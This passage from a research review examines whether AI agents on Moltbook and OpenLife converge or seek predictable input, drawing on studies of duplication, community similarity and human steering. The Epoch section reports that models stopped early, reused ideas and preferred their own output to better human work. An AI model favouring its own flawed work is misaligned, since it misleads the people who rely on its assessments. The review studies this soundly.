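where a is an output's average distance from the same agent's other outputs, and b is its average distance from those of the nearest other agent. A score near zero means that the agents' outputs overlap. The average started near zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then stayed well above its starting level. In Discord conversation it remained near zero throughout, perhaps partly because agents answering the same message will write about the same thing.

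This counts against the idea that all agents drift toward one state, but each agent could still have been narrowing toward a state of its own. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.2. The score rises to 0.6 if the agents move apart until b is 1.0, but also if they stay where they are and each becomes more repetitive, so that a falls to 0.2. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music and another wrote essay after essay, which could be this kind of narrowing. Reporting a and b separately would show whether the agents moved apart or became more repetitive.

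Passive narrowing is plausible here because the program put the agents' own descriptions of themselves into their prompts each time they woke. The different underlying models might also explain some of the separation. Comparing only the two Claude agents would remove that difference and show the effect of their separate histories more clearly.

### The first days of Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit on which AI agents write the posts and comments, opened in late January 2026. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent's owner installs instructions for the agent to fetch a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow it. The agent might then read the feed, comment or write a post.

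Holtz (2026), *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, covers about 129,000 posts and comments from Moltbook's first three and a half days, 34.1% of which were exact copies. Several of the most copied messages promoted cryptocurrencies. Holtz attributes 16.1% of all messages to just seven templates, although the counts listed for them add up to 9,639, or about 7.5%. One short phrase was repeated so often that its word pairs appeared about 81,000 times. This might have been a model stuck in a repetition loop or deliberate spam, and it's impossible to tell which from the text alone.

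A search for exact copies misses any that differ by even one character. To look for looser copying, Holtz took the messages that had no duplicates and measured Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two messages share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. Two messages of ten distinct words each, with one word in common, score 1/19, or 0.053. The average on Moltbook was 0.041, and only 0.2% of pairs scored above 0.5.

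Moltbook therefore had many verbatim copies but few near-copies. This fits automated spam better than many agents gradually drifting toward the same text, because drift should leave many messages that are similar but not identical. But Jaccard similarity misses paraphrases, so agents could still have been repeating the same ideas in different words.

### A stable average made of varied posts

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) compared posts by meaning. They averaged the embeddings of each day's posts and found that, after the initial rush, the average hardly changed from day to day. Yet individual posts were quite unlike one another, and how much they differed also changed little over time.

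The two results fit together easily. Think of each embedding as an arrow of length 1. When the arrows point in many directions they partly cancel, so their average is a shorter arrow. The average similarity between posts on two different days is

(similarity of the two daily averages) × L₁ × L₂,

where L₁ and L₂ are the lengths of the average arrows. If the averages point in the same direction and each has a length of 0.4, two posts have an average similarity of only 0.16. A steady average is also what one would expect from any large crowd whose mix of interests stays the same. With thousands of posts a day, individual differences cancel out, and the average can stay still without anything pulling the posts toward it.

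Li and colleagues ran a better test of convergence by following individual agents. They split each agent's posts into an earlier and a later half and checked whether the later posts were closer to the average of the whole site. Agents were as likely to move away from the average as toward it. Their posts also did not become more similar to posts they had commented on, or to their own posts that had received the most votes. In the vote test, shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same result.

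Other researchers disagree about the votes. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites work in which agents shifted toward content that others upvoted, and drifted from their assigned roles toward behaviour more typical of their training data. This drift from roles would be closer to a pull toward probable text. Li and colleagues' analysis might not detect it, because the average Moltbook post may be quite different from a given model's most typical continuation.

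Agents may also have ignored one another because little of what they read stayed in their context. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, while Li and colleagues list memory as one of the platform's features. Owners can configure their agents differently, so each description may fit some agents. An agent that starts afresh every half hour also has little chance to narrow its output by rereading its own text.

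### Whether the communities are alike

Agents on Moltbook post in topical communities, as people do on Reddit. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) chose five topics with a community on both sites and trained a simple classifier to guess a message's community from its words. The classifier was right 60.3% of the time for Moltbook and 74.1% for Reddit. With five equally common communities, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Moltbook's communities therefore seemed less distinct from one another than Reddit's.

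Much of the blurring came from agents that posted in several communities. About a third of the Moltbook agents wrote in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the Reddit users. When Goyal and colleagues removed these agents and users, accuracy rose to 80.2% for Moltbook and stayed almost the same for Reddit, at 73.5%. The communities also shared fewer of their distinctive words. An agent that writes in the same style everywhere makes communities look alike even if the agents aren't becoming more alike.

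The rise to 80.2% may overstate how distinct the topics were. Another classifier, choosing among 50 authors, identified the right agent 89.6% of the time but the right Reddit user only 45.8%. If an agent posts in only one community, a classifier can identify the community just by recognising the agent. Training the community classifier on some agents and testing it on others would show how much of its success depends on topic.

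The second classifier's results are also relevant to narrowing, because individual agents were still much easier to recognise than people when the researchers used the same number of texts from each author. Each agent's posts varied less in length than a person's. So each agent had predictable habits, but these differed between agents. A fixed prompt could produce such habits from the first post, and the study doesn't test whether they became stronger over time.

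*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro et al., 2026) covers a much longer period. It compares 3.25 million Moltbook posts, up to the end of July 2026, with about six months of Reddit posts from 2008, when Reddit users had just gained the ability to create communities. The researchers averaged the embeddings of up to 200 post titles per community and measured the distance between every pair of averages. The mean distance was smaller on Moltbook (0.615) than on Reddit (0.662). Moltbook's communities became more alike toward the end of the period, and their content matched their names less and less.

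The gap is modest, about 7% of Reddit's figure, but resampling the communities suggests that it isn't due to chance. Di Ciocco and colleagues did not repeat the comparison without agents that post in several communities, so the explanation from the five-community study could apply here too. Titles also leave out most of a post, and people writing in 2008 differ from agents in 2026 in many ways besides being human.

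| Study | Period | What it compares | Main result for Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Whole messages, for exact copies | 34.1% are duplicates |
| Li and colleagues | First weeks | Meaning of posts, day by day | Stable average, varied posts |
| Goyal and colleagues | First two weeks | Words used in five communities | Less distinct than on Reddit, until agents active in several communities are removed |
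| Di Ciocco and colleagues | First six months | Meaning of titles, by community | Less distinct than on early Reddit |

The last three results can all be true. Suppose a site has separate communities for music, cooking and chess, and the agents start posting about all three subjects in every community. The communities become alike, but the posts on the site as a whole are as varied as before and their average doesn't change. Something like this seems to have happened, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions. This mixing makes it harder to guess a post's subject from its community, so the environment becomes less predictable.

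Two of the studies also seem to disagree about how widely agents spread their activity, but both findings can be true. Di Ciocco and colleagues report that agents concentrated their comments in fewer communities than Reddit users did, while Goyal and colleagues found that far more agents than people were active in several communities. An agent that writes 95 comments in one community and five in another fits both descriptions. In the five-community data, Moltbook agents also wrote on average more than six times as much as people did, which gave them more chances to appear in a second community.

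### Human steering, shared instructions and spam

People may have directed much of this activity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify autonomous agents from the timing of their posts, reasoning that a scheduler wakes an agent at regular intervals, whereas a human prompts it irregularly. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the mean gap. Gaps of four, four and four hours score 0, while gaps of one, one and ten hours score 1.06. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, and Li treats these as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human influence.

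The first figure is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on schedule may not post every time. If it posts at each waking with probability p, its score is √(1 − p), so an agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and falls in the ambiguous group. Outages also raise the score. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours in early February, and an agent with 19 gaps of exactly four hours would score 1.45 if that outage were counted as another gap.

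Activity after the shutdown provides better evidence that irregular timing reflects human involvement. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li also traced six viral episodes, including a crustacean religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often within a second of one another, so a few operators could produce a large share of the sameness on the site.

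Agents that follow the same instructions at the same intervals will also resemble one another, whether or not they have any preference about what they read. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked six changes to the instruction files that Moltbook sends to its agents. New posting limits and content filters changed behaviour at once. Advice such as staying on topic had no visible effect until Moltbook made it a step in the agents' checklist. A redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of daily posts.

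On Moltbook, 91.4% of the agents that wrote posts never returned to their own threads, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent can't learn to make its future input predictable if it doesn't read the replies its actions produce. Despite its size, Moltbook is therefore a poor place to test whether agents actively seek predictability.

### Open-ended work with an assigned goal

Strong models also produce typical ideas and stop early when they have a goal but must decide how to reach it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on graphic design, planning research projects and other tasks that staff regularly do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when the researchers applied the standards they use for human work.

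A second round in November 2026 covered six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

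Reusing an idea is consistent with a tendency to produce probable text, since a model can usually predict its own writing easily. But reusing ideas and stopping early both have more ordinary explanations. If a model can't tell which new ideas are promising, it does better with a proven one. It may stop early because it overrates its first attempt, or because its training rewarded finished answers.

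Avoiding surprise could contribute to agents' reliance on first attempts, since they can't fully predict the results of a second. To test this, researchers could have the program make the second attempt automatically and offer the model the result without requiring extra work. A model that had stopped only to save effort should read the result, whereas one that avoided surprise should tend to leave it unread, especially when it was hard to guess. Agents often didn't use planted solutions even after seeing them, so the researchers would have to make sure that the model had noticed the offer.

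### Measuring surprisal outside the laboratory

None of these studies measured how well an agent predicted what it was about to read. As with self-talk, variety in meaning is a poor substitute for that measurement, since an agent could post ten very different messages but repeat them in the same order, which would make them easy to predict. On Moltbook, researchers usually don't know which model an agent runs on, so they can't calculate its surprisal from the public posts.

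OpenLife offers a better opportunity to test this because its agent nyx runs on Gemma 4 26B, an open model, and the researchers keep full transcripts. They could use the same model to compute the surprisal of every incoming message and tool result, given the context nyx had at the time. Falling surprisal over several weeks wouldn't be enough to show that nyx prefers predictable states, since it also gains memories that help it predict. Its quiet role on the Discord server isn't enough either, because a small model may contribute less and every agent had a budget that gave it a reason to save energy.

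The researchers could add the missing intervention by adapting the test with two swapped tools. They would give nyx one channel of routine messages and one of varied messages, both free to read, and swap the two channels' contents every week.
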